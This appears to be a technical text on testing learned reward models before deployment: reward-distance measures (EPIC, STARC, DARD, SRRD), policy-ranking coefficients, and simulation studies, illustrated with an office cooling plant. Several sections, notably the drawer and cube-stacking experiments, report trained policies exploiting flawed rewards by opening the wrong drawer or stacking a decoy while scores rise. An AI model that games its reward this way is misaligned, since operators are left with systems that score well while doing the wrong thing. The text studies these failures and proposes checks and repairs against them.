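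The second step is to compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and convert it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The shaped copy has a correlation of 1 with the original, so its distance is 0. Without canonicalisation, the correlation would be 0.71 and the distance 0.38. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$, unrelated rewards give a distance of 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards give a distance of 1.

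Comparing rewards directly can also reveal a difference that training a policy would miss. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When every move succeeds, both rewards lead to the same best path, so training a policy on each would suggest that the rewards are equivalent. If the agent can slip, only one of them favours the longer way round. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

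### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the true return that an operator loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. If $\pi^*_R$ is the best policy for the true reward $R$ and $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ is the best policy for the learned reward $\hat R$, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R, \hat R),$$

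where $J_R$ is the expected true return and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The number $K$ describes coverage. No transition may be more than $K$ times as likely under either best policy, at any time step, as it is in the coverage distribution.

This bound is very loose. Suppose every true reward is +1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that returns lie between −100 and 100 and no policy can lose more than 200. Even with perfect coverage, $K = 1$, a correlation of 0.9 gives a bound of about 358. The correlation has to exceed roughly 0.97 before the bound falls below 200. There is also no guarantee in the case that engineers worry about, where the best policy for the learned reward visits a transition that the data do not contain, because then no finite $K$ exists.

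Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, raise a further objection, which is that the bound depends on the size of the reward and not on how much return is at stake. Suppose a reward pays 100 every minute whatever happens, plus up to 1 for comfort. The constant 100 makes the bound large, although no controller can gain or lose it. Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC, has a bound without this defect. If the learned reward ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

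$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big)\, d(R,\hat R)$$

for some constant $U$. This covers any two policies, which is useful because real training rarely finds the best one. There is also a lower bound: when the distance is large, some pair of policies exists for which following the learned reward loses a corresponding amount of true return.

One way to compute a STARC distance starts by picking any fixed policy $\pi$ and working out its value function $V^\pi(s)$, the return it expects from each state. The canonical reward is then

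$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows the plant's actual behaviour after action $a$ in state $s$. The remaining steps scale each canonical reward to a standard size and measure how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues tested this on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC.

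The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, which a cooling plant does not have. The distance can still be estimated for such a plant, but the estimate may be poor. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and its shaped copy at about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. They attribute the error to noise, which always increases the estimate. The estimate for a reward with a second, unwanted target was 1.26, so the estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a gate that required a distance below a fixed number would have been meaningless.

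### Transitions that never happen

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other state, including pairs that are physically impossible as transitions. In the office, they would include a room that cools from 28 °C to 21 °C within a minute. A learned reward's training data contains no such jump, so its score there is arbitrary, yet it still affects the distance EPIC computes.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random next states with states that a model of the plant predicts. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, uses

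$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$ and $S''$ one that can follow $s'$. Only the last term can still contain impossible transitions, and those tend to be close to possible ones.

The change made a large difference in a task where an agent had to avoid bouncing balls. A reward fitted directly to a shaped copy of the true reward trained policies that did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. On transitions from random actions, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about the same as for an unrelated reward, while its DARD distance was 0.03. In a robot-arm task, EPIC ranked two rewards in the wrong order. Policies trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 32.8 and those trained on the directly fitted reward earned 82.3, but EPIC placed the preference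 reward slightly closer to the true one, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the fitted one. That gap is small for such a large difference in return, so the DARD distance was a poor guide to how bad the preference reward was.

If all the transitions available from a state earn nearly the same reward, DARD's comparison consists mostly of noise. Wulfe and colleagues found this with smooth rewards and short time steps, and a slow plant, such as a room that warms by a few hundredths of a degree per minute, is likely to have the same problem. Longer time steps might help. Wulfe and colleagues also gave no bound on regret, as Skalse and colleagues point out.

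Both distances also become less reliable when the data contain only a few of the transitions they need. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, although an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In a smaller example with eight states, they canonicalised one transition under many random shapings, which should always give the same result. With complete data it did, but EPIC's result had a standard deviation of 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

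Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, SRRD, computes its averages over states that follow one another in the data. This leaves some shaping behind, so they add four terms to cancel it. Write $\bar R(X,Y)$ for the average reward, over random actions, for moving from a state in $X$ to a state in $Y$. The canonical reward is then

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \bar R(s,S_2) &+ \gamma\big[\bar R(s',S_1) - \bar R(S_3,S_4) + \bar R(S_3,S_6) - \bar R(S_2,S_6)\big]\\ &+ \gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \bar R(S_4,S_5)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

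The states in $S_1$ follow $s'$, and those in $S_2$ follow $s$. $S_3$ contains all the states in which recorded transitions begin, and the states in $S_4$ follow those in $S_3$. The states in $S_5$ follow those in $S_1$, and the states in $S_6$ follow those in $S_2$.

Let $M$ be the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that the leftover shaping, relative to the largest possible canonical reward, is at most $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. They assume that the data include nearly all transitions that the plant's dynamics allow, and a smaller upper bound does not prove that the error is smaller in a given case. SRRD also did better than EPIC in their simulations, however. When agents could move only to neighbouring cells, the data covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions. EPIC then did little better than a plain correlation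 without canonicalisation, while SRRD stayed much closer to the correct distance of 0. They also give an upper bound on regret that shrinks to zero as the distance does.

For a cooling plant with a year of logs from one controller, SRRD is probably the most suitable of these distances. But each of them compares the learned reward with another reward, so it measures accuracy only if that other reward is the true one, which the operator doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models with different methods or data and trusting the largest group that agrees, but the models in that group may still share a mistake.

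Engineers can still measure the distance between a refitted reward and the version that last passed a gate, and repeat more of the tests if it is large. In a simulator that models desk temperatures, they can also write a reference reward from those temperatures and measure the learned reward's distance from it.

### Ranking policies without a reference reward

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) avoid the reference by building a series of policies whose correct order they know. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) measures whether the reward ranks the policies in that order.

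The method starts from pairs of runs in which people preferred one. From the preferred runs it estimates $Q^E(s,a)$, the return an expert would get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then trains a first policy $\pi_1$ to imitate the rejected runs and improves it step by step:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big(Q^E(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_k}[Q^E(s,a')]\big)\Big).$$

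Each update shifts probability towards actions with higher expert values, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the step. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions, whose values are 1 and 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the update raises the chance of the better action to 73%. Wang and colleagues prove that exact updates improve the true return from every state until the policy matches the expert.

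The last step is to run each policy several times from the starting state of each pair, score the runs with the candidate reward and rank the policies by average score. PPAC is the rank correlation between this ranking and the known one, averaged over the starting states. With five policies, swapping two neighbours lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.9. The drop is the same for the two worst policies as for the two best, although swapping the best two matters more if an optimiser will use the reward.

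Wang and colleagues tested five rewards in ten versions of a grid puzzle with a key and a door, and on a simulated running robot. Two of the rewards gave a bonus for an unrelated second goal. For comparison, they computed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures agreement on pairs of runs.

| Reward | PPAC, grid puzzle | PPAC, running robot | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, both tasks |
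|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Shaped copy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Constant or random | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1 |

PPAC separated the flawed rewards from the good ones, but the pairwise coefficient did not, partly because the pairs were easy. Each pair contrasted a fully trained policy with a half-trained one, and even a reward with a large unwanted bonus scored the better run higher. Pairs chosen to include the second goal might have exposed the problem. The study also computed a STARC distance from the true reward. On the running robot, this distance was larger for the shaped copy than for the reward with the small bonus, the same kind of estimation error that Skalse and colleagues had encountered.

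PPAC's assumptions are demanding. All the preferred runs must come from one policy that is optimal under the true reward, and all the rejected runs from one other policy. Both runs in a pair must start from the same state. The experiments nearly satisfied these conditions by design, since the preferred runs came from policies trained on the true reward. In the office, the baseline controller produced both half-hours in every comparison, so there is no expert to imitate. PPAC also needs fresh runs of every policy in the series, which for a physical plant requires a simulator. Where these conditions hold, PPAC is attractive, particularly for comparing many candidate rewards, because engineers build the series only once. Wang and colleagues caution that even a high score validates the reward only within the range of the runs provided.

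### Whether offline scores predict useful rewards

All these checks assume that a reward that scores well on recorded data will also train better policies. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RoboReward*, using vision-language models, which take images and text as input, as reward models. The models scored a video of each episode from 1 to 5, in whole numbers, based on how far the robot got with its task.

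The first experiments used three simulated manipulation tasks in which the simulator supplied the true progress. The measure of accuracy was the mean absolute error on held-out episodes,

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|,$$

so predicting 4 when the truth is 5 adds an error of 1. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues took one model before fine-tuning and at several points during it, and ran reinforcement learning with each version. The correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policies was 0.83.

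This is good evidence that a clearly inaccurate reward is a bad training signal. But a correlation of 0.83 leaves about 30% of the variation in performance unexplained, and the versions ranged from an untrained judge to a fully trained one, so the experiment gives less guidance on the harder choice between two fairly accurate rewards. An average error also does not show which failures a model scores too generously, such as a robot acting on the wrong object. The link between reward accuracy and performance can be weaker still for planning controllers. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, harder search lowered the true return even with accurate rewards.

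Policies trained with rewards learned from progress labels did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's true reward for success, but policies trained with a reward learned from success-or-failure labels did significantly worse. Rounding progress to five levels made little difference, and people find five levels easier to label consistently.

The benchmark contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of real robots, with scores that people checked. Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues made failures from them. They either kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a robot picking up a cup became a robot failing to pick up a plate, or cut the video off before the robot had finished. This is an easy way to get failures for testing, but the failures all look like part of a success or like success at a different task.

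None of the 22 models tested was good at every task. The team's two purpose-trained models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth, ahead of much larger general models. The team then used the larger of the two as the reward for reinforcement learning on a real robot. It led to much higher task success than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, and closed much of the gap to rewards given by people. A reward developed on recorded episodes can therefore be useful on real equipment, but a comparison of only two learned rewards is too small to show how closely the benchmark predicts success on a real robot.

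### Errors outside the records

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward specifically to defeat offline tests. In a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal, their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward with three sets of transitions, and separately trained policies on it.

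| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture of both | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked better than the reward learned from preferences when tested on either random actions or expert runs, but the policy trained on it performed very badly. Neither set of runs visited the area where Mirage was wrong often enough to reveal the error. The mixture revealed it because the expert actions got around the wall and the random actions then explored the other side.

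A less artificial case in the same maze used two rewards learned from demonstrations by a method that trains a policy alongside the reward. Those policies did well, with true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable on the path the first policies took and wrong elsewhere.

An operator cannot let a real plant take random actions to improve the mixture. Engineers can instead map the logs' coverage by counting how many records fall in each combination of outdoor temperature, airflow and room temperature, and treat the reward as untested where the count is near zero. In the office, the baseline controller never blew the coldest air at full flow when the wall sensor already read 23 °C, because that much cooling was never needed. The logs therefore contain no such afternoon, and the reward's score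 for one is unknown until an optimiser tries it in a simulator.

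## Optimising against the reward in simulation

Engineers train policies in a simulator to earn as much of the learned reward as they can, then measure what those policies do to the simulated plant. The optimiser can produce situations that earlier tests missed, without making anyone uncomfortable. These may reveal errors in the reward that a policy can exploit.

### Setting up the test

The engineers first freeze the reward, including its inputs and scaling, so that all the results apply to the same version. They choose an initial policy, such as a network that imitates the baseline controller, and train it against the frozen reward several times with different random seeds. They save the policy at regular intervals during training, because a failure can grow and then shrink.

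The engineers judge each saved policy by the outcome measures. A good enough building simulator computes the temperature at every desk, so they can count how often an occupied room has a cool sensor and warm desks. Training directly raises the learned reward, so it will nearly always rise, and a rise is evidence only that the optimiser works.

Bad behaviour can also come from a fault in the simulator or from a weak training algorithm. For comparison, the engineers therefore train the same initial policy on the simulator's true objective, with the same algorithm and number of episodes. For the office, this objective could be the reference reward based on simulated desk temperatures. If the cool-sensor failure grows only under the learned reward, the reward is the likely cause. If it grows under both, they should check the task, the simulator and the algorithm. If the policy trained on the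 true objective doesn't improve at all, the training is too weak to test any reward, so a clean result for the learned reward is little evidence that it is sound.

### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues ran this kind of test in *CriticHack*. In their drawer task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the run counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator's drawer positions determine the outcome, and the reward models never receive them.

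Robometer, a published reward model for robots, scores a run from eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The score is the estimated probability, at the last frame, that the robot has succeeded. Luo and colleagues took a policy trained only on demonstrations and trained it further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5,040 episodes per training run. They tested every trained policy on the same 512 random seeds. For the control, the reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, as a fraction of 54 mm.

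They repeated the test with RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two reward models that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained. They also tried the setup that Robometer's developers recommend for reinforcement learning. It subtracts a penalty at every time step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the episode once the success probability passes 0.6.

The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points. The 95% intervals for the wrong-object changes extend about 4 points either way.

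| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | All runs that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True task completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

An engineer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that all three learned rewards worked. Training on Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control, training on true completion, which identifies the learned reward as the cause of the increase. When Luo and colleagues added three more training runs for each of these two rewards, the difference over all eight was 8.3 points.

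Success rose by 10.0 points over the eight Robometer runs, but about half of that gain came from attempts that opened the middle drawer and also pulled out the upper one. These attempts don't count as wrong-object failures because the task succeeded. Engineers should therefore also count how often the bad event occurs, whether or not the task succeeds. In the office, that means counting warm rooms with cool sensors even on days when average comfort was good.

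The success detector is another weakness of the recommended recipe. In a separate set of 4,464 drawer runs, it fired on 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also fired earlier on the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 on successes. Since the recipe penalises every step, quickly opening the wrong drawer could receive more reward than slowly opening the right one.

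The failure carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training, with 120 trials for the initial policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rewards is 4.2 to 25.0 percentage points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, although 120 trials are too few to be sure of the rise with Robometer. The physical cabinet matched the simulated one at full scale. A cooling plant will rarely match its simulator so closely, so some exploits found in simulation may not work on the plant, and others may appear only there.

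### Why the accuracy looked good

Before training, Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC was .850 on the initial policy's 512 runs, but only .539, barely better than chance, when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Write $S$ for successes, $W$ for wrong-object failures, $N$ for other failures and $F$ for all failures. Then

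$$A_{S,F} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N},$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 of those and 352 others, so $\lambda = 0.17$. The AUROC against other failures was .914, and $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.85$. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues also rescored the recorded runs with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer did distinguish between kinds of task. But with "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while failed runs that had opened the top one averaged 0.60, so it did not correctly match the drawer to the instruction. This test needs no new runs, and it would work for any reward that takes a target as an input, such as a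 temperature setpoint.

### Which outcomes become more common

A failure does not have to outscore success in order to grow. To see why, suppose that training balances two aims: earning more reward, and staying close to the initial policy. Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability of a run $\tau$ under the initial policy, $r(\tau)$ the run's reward, and $q(\tau)$ its probability after training. The trained policy maximises

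$$\sum_\tau q(\tau)\, r(\tau) - \beta \sum_\tau q(\tau) \log\frac{q(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from $p_0$, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. The probabilities must sum to one, so we add a multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $q(\tau)$ to zero:

$$r(\tau) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)} + 1\Big) - \mu = 0.$$

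Solving for $q$ gives

$$q(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the probability of each run by the exponential of its reward and then rescales, an operation called an exponential tilt. Its strength is $1/\beta$. At zero strength nothing changes.

Now group the runs into classes. The share of class $c$ after training is

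$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to $1/\beta$ at zero strength gives

$$\frac{d \log p_\beta(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r].$$

Under weak optimisation, a class of outcomes becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average over all runs. Most runs of an unfinished policy are poor, so that average can be low. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures had an average reward of 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the average over all runs was 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-object failures.

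### The tilt in the office

Suppose the office engineers simulate 200 days with an initial policy. On 60 days everyone is comfortable, and each of these days earns a reward of 0.70. On 20 days a room has a cool sensor and warm desks, and the reward is 0.60. The other 120 days fail in some other way and earn 0.30. The average is

$$\frac{60 \times 0.70 + 20 \times 0.60 + 120 \times 0.30}{200} = 0.45.$$

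The cool-sensor days score above 0.45, so they should become more common. At a tilt strength of 2, the weights are $0.30\,e^{1.4} = 1.217$ for good days, $0.10\,e^{1.2} = 0.332$ for cool-sensor days and $0.60\,e^{0.6} = 1.093$ for the rest. Dividing each by their sum, 2.642, gives the second column of shares below.

| Kind of day | Reward | Initial share | Strength 2 | Strength 4.5 | Strength 20 |
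|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.70 | 30% | 46% | 65% | 96% |
| Cool sensor, warm room | 0.60 | 10% | 13% | 14% | 4% |
| Other failure | 0.30 | 60% | 41% | 21% | Under 1% |

The reward ranks every good day above every bad one, so its AUROC is 1, but the share of cool-sensor failures still grows by about a quarter at strength 2. This share peaks near strength 4.5, where the average reward has risen to 0.60, and stays above its starting value until the strength is nearly 11. The engineers save earlier policies because testing only the final one could miss this rise.

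Optimising harder works here only if the reward model's ranking is correct at the top, so it is not a safe fix. If the cool-sensor days scored 0.80 instead of 0.60, the share of good days would rise from 30% to 56% at an optimisation strength of about 6.4. Overoptimisation would then reduce it to 29% at a strength of 20, where 71% of days would have the cool-sensor failure.

Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise to feed into a frozen network. In one training run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Across 26 restricted settings, covering both of their tasks and two reward models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was .89 for wrong-object failures and .79 for success. But they set the strength of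 each tilt to match the reward gain reached in training, so the predicted sizes of these changes depend partly on the training results.

The tilt only approximates the effect of ordinary training. It predicted that Robometer would raise success by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Such errors arise partly because the formula can only change how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, while training can create new ones.

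### A check before training

The rule needs only runs of the initial policy, so engineers can apply it before they optimise anything. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

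The same check can be used for any other named failure class. It took between 120 and 512 runs in their studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Where no simulator can label the outcomes, a person can label them from the videos. Luo and colleagues scored the initial policy's 120 trials on the real robot, and wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have flagged Robometer there too. An office team could apply the check to the baseline controller's logs if the failure occurs in them often enough to give a useful average.

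The fourth step takes some judgement, because which runs count as "the runs they compete with" depends on the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of run, so it should be compared with the average over all runs.

In this task, the robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, stands nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, it usually reached for the same place and stacked the other cube. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target, so its score should be compared with the average score of target stacks.

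Robometer gave stacks higher scores when the robot took the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer would make wrong-object stacks more frequent when the near-red decoy stood in that position, and they rose from 20% of runs to 69%. In the control, training on true success eliminated them. With the two cubes swapped, the same bias favoured the target, and training on Robometer also eliminated wrong-object stacks. A team that tested only the swapped layout would have approved the reward. The office engineers should likewise simulate rooms with the wall sensor in different places.

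In the swapped layout, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, target stacks 0.73 and all runs 0.34. Comparing decoy stacks with all runs would therefore have given a false alarm. False alarms do less harm than missed failures, so a team that does not know how its policy trades one outcome for another could start with this stricter comparison and investigate any flag.

### Repairing the reward

Optimising less did not solve the drawer problem. In a second study, Luo and colleagues used another initial policy and drawer layout. After 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training on Robometer, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, and success by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4. Stopping early would have avoided most of the increase in these failures, but also lost most of the gain in success.

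They changed the reward instead. Robometer was rewarding the movement of an object that the instruction did not name. After each run, they restored the simulator to the moment of each of the eight frames, put the unnamed objects back where they had started, and rendered the frame again. Robometer then scored the new frames. This method needs no labels and no retraining of the reward model.

On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the control. In the stacking layout with the harmful bias, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong-object stacks remained. On the real robot, 10.8% of trials with the repaired reward ended in a wrong-object failure, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer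 policies. The repaired-reward trials ran after the others rather than alternating with them, so changes in conditions could explain some of the difference.

In a further experiment, rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the repair does not come from the second rendering itself. Another experiment tested a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer, and training under this rule cut the number of successes to 25 out of 512.

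Another repair is to train the reward on outcome labels. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled runs of the drawer task. It gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. Training with it as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Many plants may be able to label a few hundred runs, but those runs have to include the failure that the classifier needs to detect.

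In the office, a similar repair might be to give the reward model the simulated desk temperature instead of the wall sensor's reading during training. Nobody appears to have tested this. Desk temperature would then no longer be an independent outcome measure, and the repair would not help a planning controller on the live plant, which has only the wall sensor.

### How well the check predicted training

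Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine studies, including two studies of the repaired reward. The comparison score is the average over all runs for the drawer tasks and over target stacks for the stacking tasks. The last column gives the percentage-point change in wrong-object failures relative to the control.

| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Flagged | Wrong-object rate | Relative to control |
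|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% to 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% to 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, recommended recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% to 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% to 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% to 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% to 69% | +68.8 |
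| Stacking, cubes swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% to 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, trained with both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% to 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, repaired reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% to 0% | 0.0 |

The check predicted the right direction in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions came before training. This is strong evidence for a method that needs so few resources. However, one team ran all the studies on only two tasks, and several share an initial policy, so the results are not fully independent.

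The check does not predict how much a failure will grow. The gap between the two scores was 0.07 for the recommended recipe and 0.29 for Robometer, but wrong-object failures rose by the same amount with both, relative to the control. Gaps from different rewards are hard to compare because each reward has its own scale. When few runs show the failure, a gate would also need a confidence bound on the average score of those runs.

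The check also cannot flag a failure that never occurs in the initial policy's runs. For example, an office policy that imitates the baseline controller will never produce the afternoon of full cooling that is missing from the logs, so the check has no such run to score. The engineers still need to optimise against the reward and see whether the trained policies produce one.

### Testing the simulator

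These results all depend on whether the simulator ranks policies as the real plant would. Le, Posh and colleagues (2026) compared a simulator directly with the real plant, a motorised artificial leg, in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers*. Their reward was a hand-written measure of how closely the joints follow able-bodied walking, so the study tests the simulator rather than a learned reward.

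Each of three participants first walked for three minutes with the standard controller. The simulator replays the recorded hip motion and ground forces, slightly correcting the forces to keep the foot at the right angle. It then computes how the knee and ankle would move under a different controller. This avoids modelling how the person controls their muscles.

The correlation between simulated and measured rewards was between 0.96 and 0.997, and the learned controllers improved the reward by 42–59% over the standard one. Le and colleagues tested only the simulator's top three to five policies, out of more than 5,000, on each person. The best policy on the real leg was therefore bound to be among the simulator's top five, as they report, and the comparison cannot show whether the simulator wrongly rejected a better one.

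Replaying recordings is also accurate only if the recorded behaviour would have been the same under the new controller. Le and colleagues assume that hip motion stays roughly the same when the knee and ankle change, and they checked this for level walking at one speed. In the office, replaying last summer's weather is safe because the weather does not respond to the air conditioning, but replaying when windows were open is riskier because people open them when a room gets stuffy.

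The office engineers can make a similar comparison without giving the learned reward any influence. They could run the baseline controller at several permitted setpoints, both on the plant and in the simulator, and check whether the two rank the setpoints in the same order for desk temperature and for energy use. They should include some setpoints they expect to perform poorly, because a simulator that ranks good policies correctly may still fail to identify a bad one.

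### When the simulator leaves something out

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a simulator lacks part of the true objective in *Sim2Signal*. They trained traffic-light controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and tested them in another, SUMO, which stood in for real roads. In SUMO, they scored the controllers on hidden objectives that weighted queues against other factors, including carbon dioxide emissions and near-collisions, which CityFlow cannot compute. For comparison, they also trained policies directly on each hidden objective in SUMO.

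Controllers trained on the usual reward nearly always did worse than the reference policies. Al Rafi and colleagues then tried three ways of adjusting the training reward, using only the total hidden score from each SUMO episode. Two of them typically produced a worse controller than no adjustment. For example, they tested PressLight, one of their two base controllers, on a network of three intersections in Bullhead City, with an objective that emphasised fairness between approaches. The reference policy scored −3.9, unadjusted PressLight scored −36.0, and the two unsuccessful methods scored −58.9 and −131.2.

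The third method, which estimates the hidden weights from short trial policies, was the only one that improved on the original policy overall. It could not do worse, because it keeps that policy as a candidate. With PressLight, its scores matched the original policy's exactly in all 20 tests on networks with several intersections, so it had apparently found nothing better. These results come from a single random seed and a second simulator rather than real roads. They suggest that engineers should not expect tuning in simulation to make a reward account for something the simulator leaves out.

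Leaving sensor limits out of a simulation can matter just as much. At a single intersection in Bullhead City, the average trip took 127 seconds under one trained controller. When the sensors could detect vehicles only within 100 metres of the stop line, the average under the same controller was 2,333 seconds. A reward model also relies on sensor data, so its test in simulation should include realistic noise, blind spots and delays.

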